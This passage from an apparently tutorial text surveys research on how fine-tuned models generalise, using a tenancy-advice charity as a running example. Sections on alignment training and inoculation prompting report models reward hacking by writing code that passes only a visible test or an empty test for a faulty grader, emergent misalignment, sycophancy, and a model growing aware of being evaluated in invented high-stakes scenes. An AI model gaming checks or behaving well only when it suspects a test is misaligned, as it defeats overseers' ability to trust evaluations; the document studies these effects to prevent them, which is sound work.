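The charity can write separating examples only for attributes it has thought of. A method from Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, avoids the need for a list, at least for classifiers. Their illustration is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier could go by the animal or by the background, and one labelled photograph of a cow in the desert would settle which is right. The method has three steps:

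1. Train one network with several output heads, each of which has to label the training examples correctly.
2. Give the heads unlabelled examples from the new context, and push their answers on these towards statistical independence.
3. Find the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most, have a person label a few, and keep the head that gets most of them right.

In the second step, Lee and colleagues minimise mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. They don't simply reward disagreement, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still rely on the same feature. Suppose the new photographs show cows and camels equally often on grass and on sand. A head that classifies by animal and a head that classifies by background then agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always contradict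 each other have a mutual information of one bit, the maximum for a choice between two labels.

The researchers tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training photographs, water birds always appeared over water and land birds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. Their method reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. Using the labels to choose the better of the two independent networks gave only 36.0%, so labels were of little use unless training had produced networks that really differed. This is further evidence that retraining with new seeds covers little of the set of equally good models. In tests that varied the number of labels, their method with four labels outperformed two fine-tuning methods with 128.

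The method worked less well on a standard set of celebrity faces, where accuracy on the worst group was 55%, compared with 81% for a rival method that had labels for every group when tuning its settings. It also needs unlabelled examples on which the possible rules give different answers. If every message the charity receives comes from England, there are no examples to separate the two heads' predictions. A few hundred unanswered messages from Ontario would be enough to start.

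*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) applies the idea to reward models, which score other models' answers. One network again has several heads, each a complete reward model. All of them may fit the available human judgements but differ on new ones. A few labelled examples from the new context determine how much weight each head gets, without retraining. A developer could use the reweighted scores to pick the best of several candidate answers. The method would be harder to apply to the model that writes the answers, because two long answers can differ in many ways unrelated to the rule in question.

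### Broader alignment training

Some alignment researchers want developers to similarly broaden the data that shape a model's values. Alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, has mostly used conversations and fairly small tasks. Such data leave open what the model would do if it had a chance to evade human control. The researchers propose adding invented scenes in which the model has such a chance, and varying their setting, length and detail. This has a precedent in robotics, where researchers who varied the colours, lighting and furniture of simulated rooms found that their flying robots coped much better with real ones.

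Critics object that a capable model may recognise invented high-stakes scenes as artificial. High stakes and an artificial look would then always occur together in the training data, so the data would fit both "behave well when the stakes are high" and "behave well when the scene looks like a test". Some critics believe this has already happened with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As they understand it, the company tried roughly this kind of training, and the model became more aware of being evaluated.

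Supporters reply that a wider range of scenes would be harder to recognise as invented, though they don't know how much this would help. Variety alone can't show which interpretation of the training data is right if every scene still looks invented. Only high-stakes examples that look real can do that, and developers have few of them. Testing for the problem is also difficult because held-out scenes from the same source will look invented too.

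The charity faces a milder version of this problem. If a language model writes all the Ontario examples in tidy prose, tidy prose will be as good a predictor of Ontario law as the location is. The invented questions should have the same kinds of misspellings and digressions as real ones, and the same model should write some of the English questions.

### Adding inferences to the training data

A model can also supply missing information by spelling out what the existing data imply. Gemini 1.5 Flash could draw conclusions from a dataset in its prompt that it did not learn when fine-tuned on the same data. Lampinen and colleagues used this difference to improve fine-tuning by having a model write out what followed from the training data and adding these inferences to the training set.

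A local prompt gave the model one sentence and asked for rephrasings and reversals. For example, given the statement that trillips are taller than zax, the model also wrote that zax are shorter than trillips. A global prompt gave the model the whole dataset and asked it to connect one document with the others.

With these additions, fine-tuned models named fictional celebrities from their descriptions about as well as models given the dataset in the prompt. The additions also improved results on made-up syllogisms. On questions about a connected body of knowledge, fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often worked better than putting the dataset in the prompt. Questions about categories for which the data gave only one fact remained difficult.

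When the researchers added inferences, they also got better results by splitting documents into single sentences. They suggest that a model learns less from a sentence if an earlier one in the same example has already made it predictable. All these results come from one family of models, and mostly from data with nonsense words.

The method can only make explicit what the data already imply, and Ontario law cannot be inferred from answers about England. But the charity could put a guide to Ontario law in the prompt, state that the charity applies the law of the place where a tenant rents, and have a model answer sample questions. An adviser would have to check the answers. Fine-tuning on them may work better than fine-tuning on the guide itself, because examples of how to respond had broader effects on models than statements of fact in several experiments. If the prompt left out the charity's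 policy, the model would answer by whatever rule it already tended to follow, and fine-tuning on those answers would reinforce that rule.

### Labelling data with its origin

Training data may also lack information about place because developers often remove details such as a news article's web address and country of publication when they prepare the text. A model may then learn that the school year starts in September and that it starts in January without learning which country each fact applies to.

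In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether keeping these details helps. They trained models from scratch on English-language news from four continents. For some models, they put each article's web address, country and continent before the headline. They trained the others on the same articles without this metadata, and kept the architecture and the amount of training the same.

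The main test used 1,700 questions that named no country and had different correct answers in two countries, such as which agency releases census figures. The researchers gave the model each question twice, with metadata for a different country each time, and checked whether its preference moved towards the correct answer in both cases.

| Model size | Pairs switched after training without metadata | Pairs switched after training with metadata | Difference |
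|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% | 1.74 points |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% | 2.77 points |

The training had a modest benefit of about 30 more pairs for the smaller model and 47 for the larger. Even with the training, the larger model failed to switch in three out of four pairs. All the models used the same random seed, so nobody knows how much a gap of two or three points would vary between runs.

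Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size. It grows in percentage points but falls from 29% to 13% of the control model's score. The prompts for the two sizes were also worded differently. The larger model's prompt included an instruction to answer for the named country "not a different country", which may explain part of the jump between the two rows.

The web address alone was nearly as useful as all the metadata together, probably because 43% of the addresses contained a country code, such as ".uk". Leaving a continent out of the training data made the models worse at predicting news from that continent, and metadata did not make up for the missing articles.

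If the charity labelled every answer in its archive "Place: England", the label would add nothing, because it would never vary and the model could learn to ignore it. The label would become useful once the archive also contained answers for other places. A date label could help sooner, because the archive already covers several years and the law changed during some of them. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest using their method for dates too, but they tested it only on geography and only in pretraining.

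### Which answers should depend on place

Even a model that knows the user's place has to know which answers should depend on it. Janowicz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Truth?*, argue that what is appropriate, truthful or legal varies between regions, and that AI systems should take this into account. They call this goal geo-alignment. For a question q and a geographic context g, which covers both place and time, let L(o | q, g) be the probabilities of the locally appropriate answers o, and let S(o | q, g) be the probabilities with which the system gives them. The system is geo-aligned if

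D(L(· | q, g), S(· | q, g)) < ε for every q and every g,

where D measures how much the two distributions differ and ε is the largest acceptable difference.

Their example is whether someone in the United States can buy pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, without a prescription. The probabilities are invented:

| Answer | Locally appropriate | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, with an ID | 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.70 |
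| It requires a prescription | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Be careful, it may count as doping | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| Divergence from the local distribution | 0 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ L·ln(L/S). System 1 does worse because it gives the most common answer almost every time, even though the rules differ between states.

The condition must hold for every place because an average can hide a serious error in a place with few users. Suppose the tenancy assistant applies English law to 80% of questions from Ontario and makes no mistakes in England. Its divergence for Ontario is ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61. If one user in 2,000 lives in Ontario, the average over all users is only 0.0008. Janowicz and colleagues themselves warn that an average obscures improbable cases.

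A system could avoid choosing by giving the answer for every region. The researchers reply that rules on pseudoephedrine vary by state, quantity and purpose and keep changing, so a complete answer would take pages of legal text. This argument is strong where the law differs, as tenancy law clearly does, but weaker for disputed facts. The researchers point out that Google Maps draws some borders differently depending on where the user is. An assistant that did the same for Kashmir might satisfy people on both sides, but it would tell them incompatible things about the same territory.

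A geo-aligned system must also recognise questions to which place is irrelevant. The speed of light, for instance, is the same everywhere.

### Stating the place in the prompt

Models often mention the user's location when the request has nothing to do with it. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this location leakage. They gave five models 100 open-ended requests that did not involve place, such as writing a metaphor about time, and repeated each request for users from 193 countries. They stated the user's country in a profile block before the request, in the system prompt, or in both. The table shows the percentage of answers that mentioned the user's location.

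| Model | Country in both places | Profile block only | System prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 31.7 | 22.3 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.4 | 17.2 | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.5 | 14.1 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.1 | 16.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 10.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 |

When the user's location was not stated, the rate was at most 0.04% for every model. When it was stated, Qwen wrote to a user in Kiribati that time is a tide there, and Gemini set an action film plot in Sydney for a user in Australia.

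To find out how much of this came from the format, the researchers kept the profile but replaced the country with "Unknown". They treat the resulting rates as the product of three factors:

leakage rate = rate without a profile × effect of the format × effect of the location.

Adding a profile to both Llama's training data and its prompts raised the rate from 0.04% to 2.86% when the profile gave the country as "Unknown", and to 31.7% when it named a real country. The profile format therefore multiplied the rate by about 72, and the real location multiplied it by a further 11. Some answers treated the placeholder as a place name, as in "the kingdom of Unknown".

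These factors overstate the importance of the format because the starting rate was only eight answers out of 19,300. The format added 2.8 percentage points, while the location added 28.9. The system prompt also told the model to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged it to mention places. For Llama with the profile block alone, the paper reports a leakage rate of 22.3%, but it also reports 1,714 answers with leakage, which would be 8.9% of 19,300.

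Leakage isn't always a fault. Col and Chan acknowledge that localised answers are often desirable, and an Australian user may well enjoy a film set in Sydney. They count only explicit mentions of a place, so their method would miss subtler changes in tone or cultural assumptions. When they fine-tuned two of the models on neutral answers, leakage barely changed in Llama and increased in Qwen. They suggest redesigning the prompt instead.

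They did not test the obvious remedy, which is to tell the model to use the location only where the answer depends on it. The charity could try this and measure how often the model ignores the location in questions about deposits, where the answer should change with the place, and how often the location alters a polite email, where it should not. The charity should also make sure that the prompt states where the user rents. A profile may instead contain her home address or current location, and a student in Leeds may be asking about her old flat in Toronto.

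### Asking the user

If the prompt does not state the place and the message gives no clue, the assistant can ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI agents ask for missing information in long tasks with tools such as file systems and code editors. They took complete instructions that agents could follow with at least partial success and removed one or two details, such as a file's location or the threshold for a filter. They then ran agents on the altered instructions and sorted the instructions by whether the agents always failed, had varying results, or reliably worked out what was missing.

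The final collection has 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks. In one condition, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had access to the missing details. The table shows results for four of the five models on MCP-Atlas, a tool-use benchmark. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Solved with full instructions | Solved with information removed | Solved when able to ask | Attempts that included a question |
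|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking recovered much, but not all, of the loss. The models differed far more on coding tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. A language model reviewed the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked questions and judged that it had asked unnecessarily in 38% of them. These models date from late 2025, so their exact rates matter less now than the differences in when they asked.

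A sentence in the system prompt changed how often a model asked questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when the prompt described the user as waiting to answer, and 124 when it described the user as a busy executive. It also recovered less of its lost performance when it asked fewer questions.

Pu and colleagues found that agents could have more trouble when a detail was replaced with a vague phrase such as "the file" than when it was deleted. The agents tended to make a confident wrong assumption about the vague phrase, whereas a deletion may leave a visible gap. A tenant's question about "my landlord" and "the deposit" also has no visible gap, so the assistant may not detect that the country, which determines the applicable law, is missing.

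The study is an imperfect guide to the tenancy case. Each of its tasks has one intended result. Without the missing detail, agents never reached that result in 121 of the 285 cases, and reached it sometimes or always in the rest. But a tenancy question that doesn't name a place has several complete answers, one for each jurisdiction, and the researchers deliberately left out requests with several valid readings. They also chose the mix of tasks, so the results don't show how often real instructions lack something essential.

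Whether the charity's assistant should ask where a user rents depends on how much harm a mistake would do compared with an extra question. Suppose it would otherwise assume England, and one in 2,000 of the users who give no clue rents elsewhere. Asking all of them is then worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2,000 times as much harm as an extra question. That is conceivable for an eviction notice but not for a dripping tap. For matters in between, the assistant could give the answer for England, say that it applies only there, and invite anyone who rents elsewhere to say so. The charity could also add a menu above the message box where each user selects their location with a click, and pass the selection to the model only when it affects the answer.

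## Changing the training when the data cannot be changed

Sometimes nobody can supply examples that show a wanted trait without an unwanted one. Suppose the charity's advisers know only English law. Every answer in its archive then combines their clear style, which the assistant should learn, with the use of English law, which it should not apply to questions from elsewhere. The charity can still change the prompts that accompany the answers, the objective that training minimises, or the model's activations during training.

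### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting changes only the prompts. During training, an instruction asks for the unwanted trait, and the developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, illustrate it with a toy case:

1. Take a set of school maths questions and rewrite every answer in Spanish and in capital letters.
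2. Put the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" before each question, and leave the questions and answers alone.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the system prompt and ask the model about other subjects.

Without step 2, the model learns to write Spanish in capitals on any subject. With step 2, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but often wrote English in capitals, which appeared in no training example. When the training prompt asked for capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

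Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed one trait without the other. The remaining answers showed both traits or neither.

| Training prompt | Test prompt | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes a helpful assistant | Helpful assistant | 1 | 3 |
| Asks for Spanish | Helpful assistant | 35 | 4 |
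| Asks for capitals | Helpful assistant | 0 | 100 |
| Describes a helpful assistant | Helpful assistant, concise | 2 | 0 |
| Asks for Spanish | Helpful assistant, concise | 75 | 0 |
| Asks for capitals | Helpful assistant, concise | 0 | 96 |

Inoculation against capitals worked almost perfectly. Inoculation against Spanish produced the intended result only about a third of the time under one test prompt and three-quarters of the time under the other. In GPT-4.1, inoculation against Spanish also weakened the habit of writing in capitals, which the model was supposed to learn.

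Developers can also apply the method to only part of a dataset. When GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, it learned to use Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added to only the Spanish examples during training, it reliably answered in French. This requires knowing which examples show the unwanted trait.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change during training. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. If the model gives probability p to the language of the training answer, the loss for that choice is −ln p. The derivative of this loss with respect to the log-odds of the choice is −(1 − p), so the push towards that language has size 1 − p. Suppose the model would choose Spanish 1% of the time without the instruction and 98%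 with it. The instruction then reduces the push towards Spanish from 0.99 to 0.02. The push towards capitals stays close to 1, because the prompt doesn't mention them.

A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers. If the prompt in this second stage described a helpful assistant, the model later answered in German even as Bob. If the prompt was "You are Alice", the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading to other prompts, so it worked only because the model already connected Alice with German. In a similar experiment with capital letters and Spanish, only one of the two names worked as well as a plain instruction.

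Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. A training prompt describing the assistant as malicious almost eliminated it in models trained on three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code also worked, but a similarly worded prompt without that detail did not.

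One result does not fit the explanation well. Models can pick up a preference from unrelated data written by another model that has it. For example, GPT-4.1 became fonder of owls after training on lists of numbers from a model that loved owls. Including a prompt about hating owls during training prevented this, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the word "owl" mattered more than the meaning of the prompt.

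### Four flawed datasets

In another paper from about the same time, also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on four datasets that each taught a useful skill together with a bad habit.

| Training data | Model | Bad habit | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that pass one visible test | Qwen2 7B | Writing code that works only for that test | Less cheating and more correct programs |
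| Restaurant reviews in which those that mention ambience always have the higher scores | Llama 3 8B | Scoring by the mention of ambience | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost on reviews with the opposite pattern |
| Maths problems in which the user's answer is always right | Gemma 2B | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most prompts that presented the user as right reduced agreement, usually with a small loss in accuracy |
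| Persuasive but abusive replies from a debating forum | Qwen2 7B | Abuse | Four of five prompts reduced abuse more than an instruction given only at test time |

The restaurant reviews resemble the charity's enlarged archive, where the partner's boilerplate always appears with Ontario law. Inoculation there would mean telling the model, during training only, to apply Ontario law whenever the boilerplate appears.

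In one version of the coding test, every training answer was a cheat. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model still wrote correct programs more often than the original model. The original, a Qwen model, had not been trained to follow instructions, and Wichers and colleagues think it learned to do so, and to write correct syntax, from the cheating answers.

They also propose choosing, before training, the prompt that brings out the unwanted trait most strongly in the original model. In four of the five cases they examined, how strongly a prompt did this correlated with its later effectiveness at between 0.57 and 0.90. The method did not help in the fifth because none of the prompts made the original Qwen model cheat. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) similarly reports that prompts meant to bring out harmful advice often failed to do so, perhaps because the original model refused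 harmful requests.

Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In the maths test, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way. Wichers and colleagues list further limits in a summary of their work: the developer must know the unwanted trait in advance, training for longer sometimes weakened the effect, and some inoculated models complied more readily with harmful requests.

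*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic nonetheless used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

### Conditionalization as a rival explanation

Developers train an inoculated model under one prompt and test it under another. That change alone could weaken whatever the model has learned, including the traits the developers wanted. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) use the term conditionalization for cases where a trained behaviour appears mainly when some feature of the training context is present. A fixed training prompt is such a feature, whatever it says.

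Riché and Warncke repeated experiments from both inoculation papers in seven settings and added two controls:

- An irrelevant training prompt, such as a fact about the planet Venus. If the unwanted trait still becomes weaker at test time, the change of prompt can weaken it without any inoculation.
- The inoculation instruction in many different wordings, usually thousands. If the wanted trait then comes back, the fixed wording had probably held it back.

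The table gives their own summary of how strongly each setting supported three claims.

| Setting | Irrelevant prompts weaken some traits | A fixed inoculation prompt weakens both traits | Rephrasing restores some of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, the opposite | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
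| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how answers are scored) | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Abusive debate replies | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Programs that pass one visible test | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the first setting, the aim was to teach French without playfulness. A fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both traits. Rephrasing the prompt in thousands of ways brought back most of the French and only a little playfulness. Rephrasing was less useful in most other settings because it also brought back much of the unwanted trait. In the reward-hacking setting, it removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment.

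The Spanish experiment is harder to interpret. Irrelevant prompts made both traits spread more widely, so fixed prompts don't always cause conditionalization. But the inoculation prompt weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one, as it had in Tan and colleagues' tests of GPT-4.1.

A training prompt can also prevent the model from learning at all. If the prompt asks for everything the training answers contain, the model can already produce those answers and has little left to learn. This may be why a prompt that asks for harmful medical advice works on a dataset of such advice. The model then learns neither the narrow habit nor its wider effects, rather than learning the habit without the effects.

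Riché and Warncke trained only one, fairly small model for each result. They conclude that inoculation prompting relies mainly on a genuine effect when it works well, but they can't say how much of any particular result is due to conditionalization. In experiments by Wichers and colleagues, prompts unrelated to the bad habit worked much worse than inoculation prompts. The results may differ because Wichers and colleagues mostly measured habits that the training answers displayed directly. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of what the answers display, and changing the prompt may weaken side effects first.

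Xu and colleagues also tested a few variants of inoculation by fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,073 examples of reward hacking and counting how often it still cheated when told not to. An ordinary inoculation prompt substantially reduced cheating, but replacing it with a string of gibberish did not. This is evidence that conditionalization does not fully explain why inoculation works.

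They then wrote the inoculation as a flag. The prompt told the model to cheat if the flag was 0 and to follow the user's intentions if it was 1. The flag was 0 in training and 1 in the test. This version was no better than leaving out inoculation, and perhaps worse. When the researchers reworded or deleted the test prompt, the flag version worked about as well as the others. The model had apparently learned to cheat when it saw the wording around the flag, largely regardless of the flag's value.

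The charity could try inoculation by putting "Answer under the law of England" before every training question and dropping the line after training. The instruction would explain why the answers follow English law, so the model might keep its original tendency to go by the user's location. But when Xu and colleagues tried something similar, with prompts that asked for English in capitals, Qwen later ignored requests for Spanish. When they trained on Spanish answers, as in Tan and colleagues' toy case, the Spanish carried over only if the prompt itself was in Spanish.

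One difference is that Qwen already answers in English by default. An inoculation prompt can do little to make a trait less surprising if the model would have shown it anyway. The original model probably applies English law to a question from Manchester without being told to, so the charity's case may be closer to the English experiment than to the Spanish one. The charity should therefore test the model with explicit requests for Ontario law after such training.

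### Traits that come back

Inoculation can make a trait rare under ordinary prompts while leaving it in the model. Tan and colleagues could bring inoculated traits back fairly easily, sometimes with a system prompt that seemed to ask for good behaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports the same pattern in models trained to take on an infamous historical identity. Without a system prompt, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models without inoculation. A differently worded inoculation lowered the rate to 2% without a system prompt, but under some test prompts those models gave misaligned answers 13% of the time. A developer who tested only without a system prompt would have chosen the second wording and missed the higher rate.

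Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what these prompts have in common. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters against capitals and against the emergent misalignment caused by five kinds of bad advice. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time under the training prompt. Other prompts produced rates in between.

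For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations just before it answered and measured their cosine similarity to the average activations from training. They also compared the wording of the test and training prompts, using a separate model that represents meaning as numbers. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how strongly they restored the trait.

| Trait and model | Rank correlation for activations | Rank correlation for text |
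|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A trait therefore tends to return when a prompt puts the model in an internal state like the one it was in during training, even if the prompt reads differently from the training prompt. Kwon and colleagues stress that this is a correlation, found in one family of models and for two traits. A developer who expects customers to write their own system prompts could still save work by ranking a large collection of such prompts on this similarity and testing the closest ones first.

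Africa and Holmes tried to prevent users from reproducing the training context. They replaced the English instruction with a new token, a unit of text added to the model's vocabulary, and first trained the token to stand for the unwanted trait. They then used it as the whole inoculation prompt and removed it from the vocabulary before testing. They compared this method with a version of ordinary inoculation that also includes clean examples. In the tests that could distinguish the two methods, when a user typed the English instruction, between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation with clean examples, compared with at most 8% after training with the new token.

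The method made one of the three models, OLMo, lose part of the trait it was meant to learn, and it did not prevent sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or harassment. Africa and Holmes conclude from the models' activations and other tests that the token hides the harmful behaviour rather than deleting it. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a special token in a similar way at an earlier stage of training, but the token did not fully confine the misaligned behaviour, which became more common under several prompts that did not contain it.

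### Less agreement without more correction

Stopping an unwanted response doesn't ensure that the right one replaces it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* uses the same kind of maths problem as Wichers and colleagues, in which a user proposes an answer. The researchers rebuilt the test so that models could not pass it by a shortcut, and counted an answer as a correction only if it rejected the user's mistake and gave the right result. They tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four random seeds.

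Placing the instruction after the user's message reduced agreement with wrong answers the most, by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 for a single prompt, but genuine corrections stayed below 0.6% of responses in every condition. Instead, the models refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's result or reasoning. Wichers and colleagues had measured sycophancy as the rate of confirming wrong answers, which a refusal lowers as much as a correction does.

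The charity would have to watch for the same substitution. If inoculation stopped the assistant from giving the Ontario tenant English law, it might leave her with vague advice or a refusal. The share of answers under English law would fall even then, so the charity should also count the answers that are correct under Ontario law.

### Holding a reference behaviour fixed

Persona-preserving regularization changes the training objective. A developer who wants a habit to appear only under one system prompt can penalise the model for changing its behaviour under another. Zhao and colleagues developed the method from their account of a default persona that all contexts share.

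Let f₀ be the model before fine-tuning and f_θ the model during it. The training examples have the system prompt s_tr, and s_ref is a reference prompt under which the model should stay as it was. For ordinary fine-tuning, the objective is

L(θ) = −E[ln f_θ(y | s_tr, x)] + E[D_KL( f₀(· | s_ref, x) ‖ f_θ(· | s_ref, x) )].

The first term trains the model to give the answers y to the questions x. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models' responses under the reference prompt, so it penalizes any change to those responses. Training updates the weights of f_θ, while the weights of f₀ and the reference prompt stay fixed. Zhao and colleagues used the model's default prompt as the reference. They got similar results by sampling answers from the original model under that prompt and mixing them into the training data.

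In the regression with a constant coordinate, the prediction at x₁ = x₂ = 0 moved from 0 to 0.5 in the run that started from b = 4 and c = 0. If the objective also penalises any change in that prediction, c has to end at 0. The data still require b + c = 5, so b becomes 5, and the new behaviour appears only where x₂ = 1.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on habits that had spread widely after training under "You are a helpful assistant". Under other prompts, the penalty reduced Qwen3-4B's mentions of goblins from 39.4% to 4.5% and its cheating on coding tests from 69.5% to 10.7%. Both habits became slightly more common under the training prompt. Llama-3.1-8B still cheated in 24.5% of cases under other prompts, down from 87.1%.

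For reinforcement learning, they reversed the two models in the divergence:

L(θ) = L_RL(θ; s_tr) + w·E[D_KL( f_θ(· | s_ref, x, y) ‖ f₀(· | s_ref, x, y) )],

where L_RL is the usual objective, w = 0.05 is the weight of the penalty, and y is now text that the current model writes under the reference prompt. This order penalises the new model heavily for doing things that the old one almost never did. If the old model used some trick in 0.1% of cases and the new one uses it in 40%, the divergence is about 2.1. In the order used for ordinary fine-tuning, it would be about 0.5.

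The experiment used programming problems with a faulty grader, which a model could pass by writing an empty test. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B under a prompt describing a programmer and tested it under four prompts, one of which forbade cheating. The table gives the range of cheating rates and the average accuracy across the four prompts.

| Training | Cheating | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
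| None | 0% | 39.5% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 42–55% | 44.0% |
| With a penalty under the training prompt | 0% | 40.3% |
| With inoculation prompting | 23–45% | 39.1% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

Cheating fell from between 42% and 55% to at most 0.2%. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning, which keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost most of the gain in accuracy. The method's advantage over that penalty is about four points of accuracy, which is much less certain than the fall in cheating because results varied by a few points between runs.

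Cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, where the new penalty does not apply directly. With ordinary fine-tuning, it had remained under that prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training differ because reinforcement learning can reward a trick only after the model has tried it. A penalty that makes the trick rarer in general makes the model less likely to try it during training. Fine-tuning on examples of cheating teaches the trick whether or not the model would have tried it.

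The charity could not copy this method directly, because the penalty protects behaviour under the default system prompt and the charity's tenants all write under its own. In a variant that nobody has tested, the charity could collect questions from Ontario, without answers, and penalise changes from the original model's answers under the charity's prompt. This would help only if the original model applies Ontario law correctly, because the penalty preserves bad answers as well as good ones.

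### Removing an internal direction

Some methods change activations during training. Wichers and colleagues describe preventative steering as a form of inoculation that acts directly on activations, whereas inoculation prompting changes the prompt. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) remove an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains, so that the model has to learn the task without it.

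The method treats a concept as a direction in the space of activations. With v as a vector of length 1 in that direction, each activation vector h becomes

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from h = (3, 4) leaves h′ = (0, 4). The developer uses interpretability tools to find candidate directions, then inspects them and chooses which to remove. After training, the model runs without the removal. Casademunt and colleagues report that this method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold in a test on emergent misalignment, without changing the training data.

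In the charity's case, the method would suit the partner's boilerplate. If the charity could find the direction that represents the boilerplate and remove it during training, the assistant would have to connect Ontario law with something else, most likely the user's location. Other directions might still carry the same information, since a model can represent a fixed string of words in many ways.

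Removing a direction would not help with the original archive, because the unwanted rule there does not use the place. In the regression, if b and c started at 0 and x₂ were removed during training, b would stay at 0 and c would rise to 5, which corresponds to "always apply English law". If training started from b = 4 and c = 0, c would still rise to 5 but b would stay at 4. Once x₂ was restored, the model would add 9 instead of the 5 that fits the data. It is therefore risky to remove a concept that the model already uses for the task.

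### What the developer has to know

Each method replaces the missing examples with something the developer already knows.

| Method | Knowledge it requires | When it might help the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait, and a prompt that brings it out | Fine-tuning teaches a new habit, such as citing English statutes to everyone |
| Persona-preserving regularization | A context in which the original model behaves well | The original model already gives Ontario tenants the right law |
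| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The internal direction of a concept the model should not use | The assistant relies on the partner's boilerplate |

An inoculation prompt is the easiest of the three methods to try, since it needs only a sentence and no access to the model's internals. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 this way through OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning service. The other two methods need control over the training procedure, though a developer can approximate persona-preserving regularization by adding the original model's answers to the data.

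None of these methods will find an attribute that nobody has noticed. If the charity has never thought about the user's country, it won't write a prompt about English law or look for a direction that represents the boilerplate. Persona-preserving regularization depends least on noticing the attribute in advance, because it needs no description of the unwanted trait. In the programming experiment, the penalty was defined without reference to cheating or the faulty grader. But the penalty compares the old and new models only on the inputs the developer supplies. If those are all questions from England, the assistant can lose its ability to advise the Ontario tenant without increasing the penalty.
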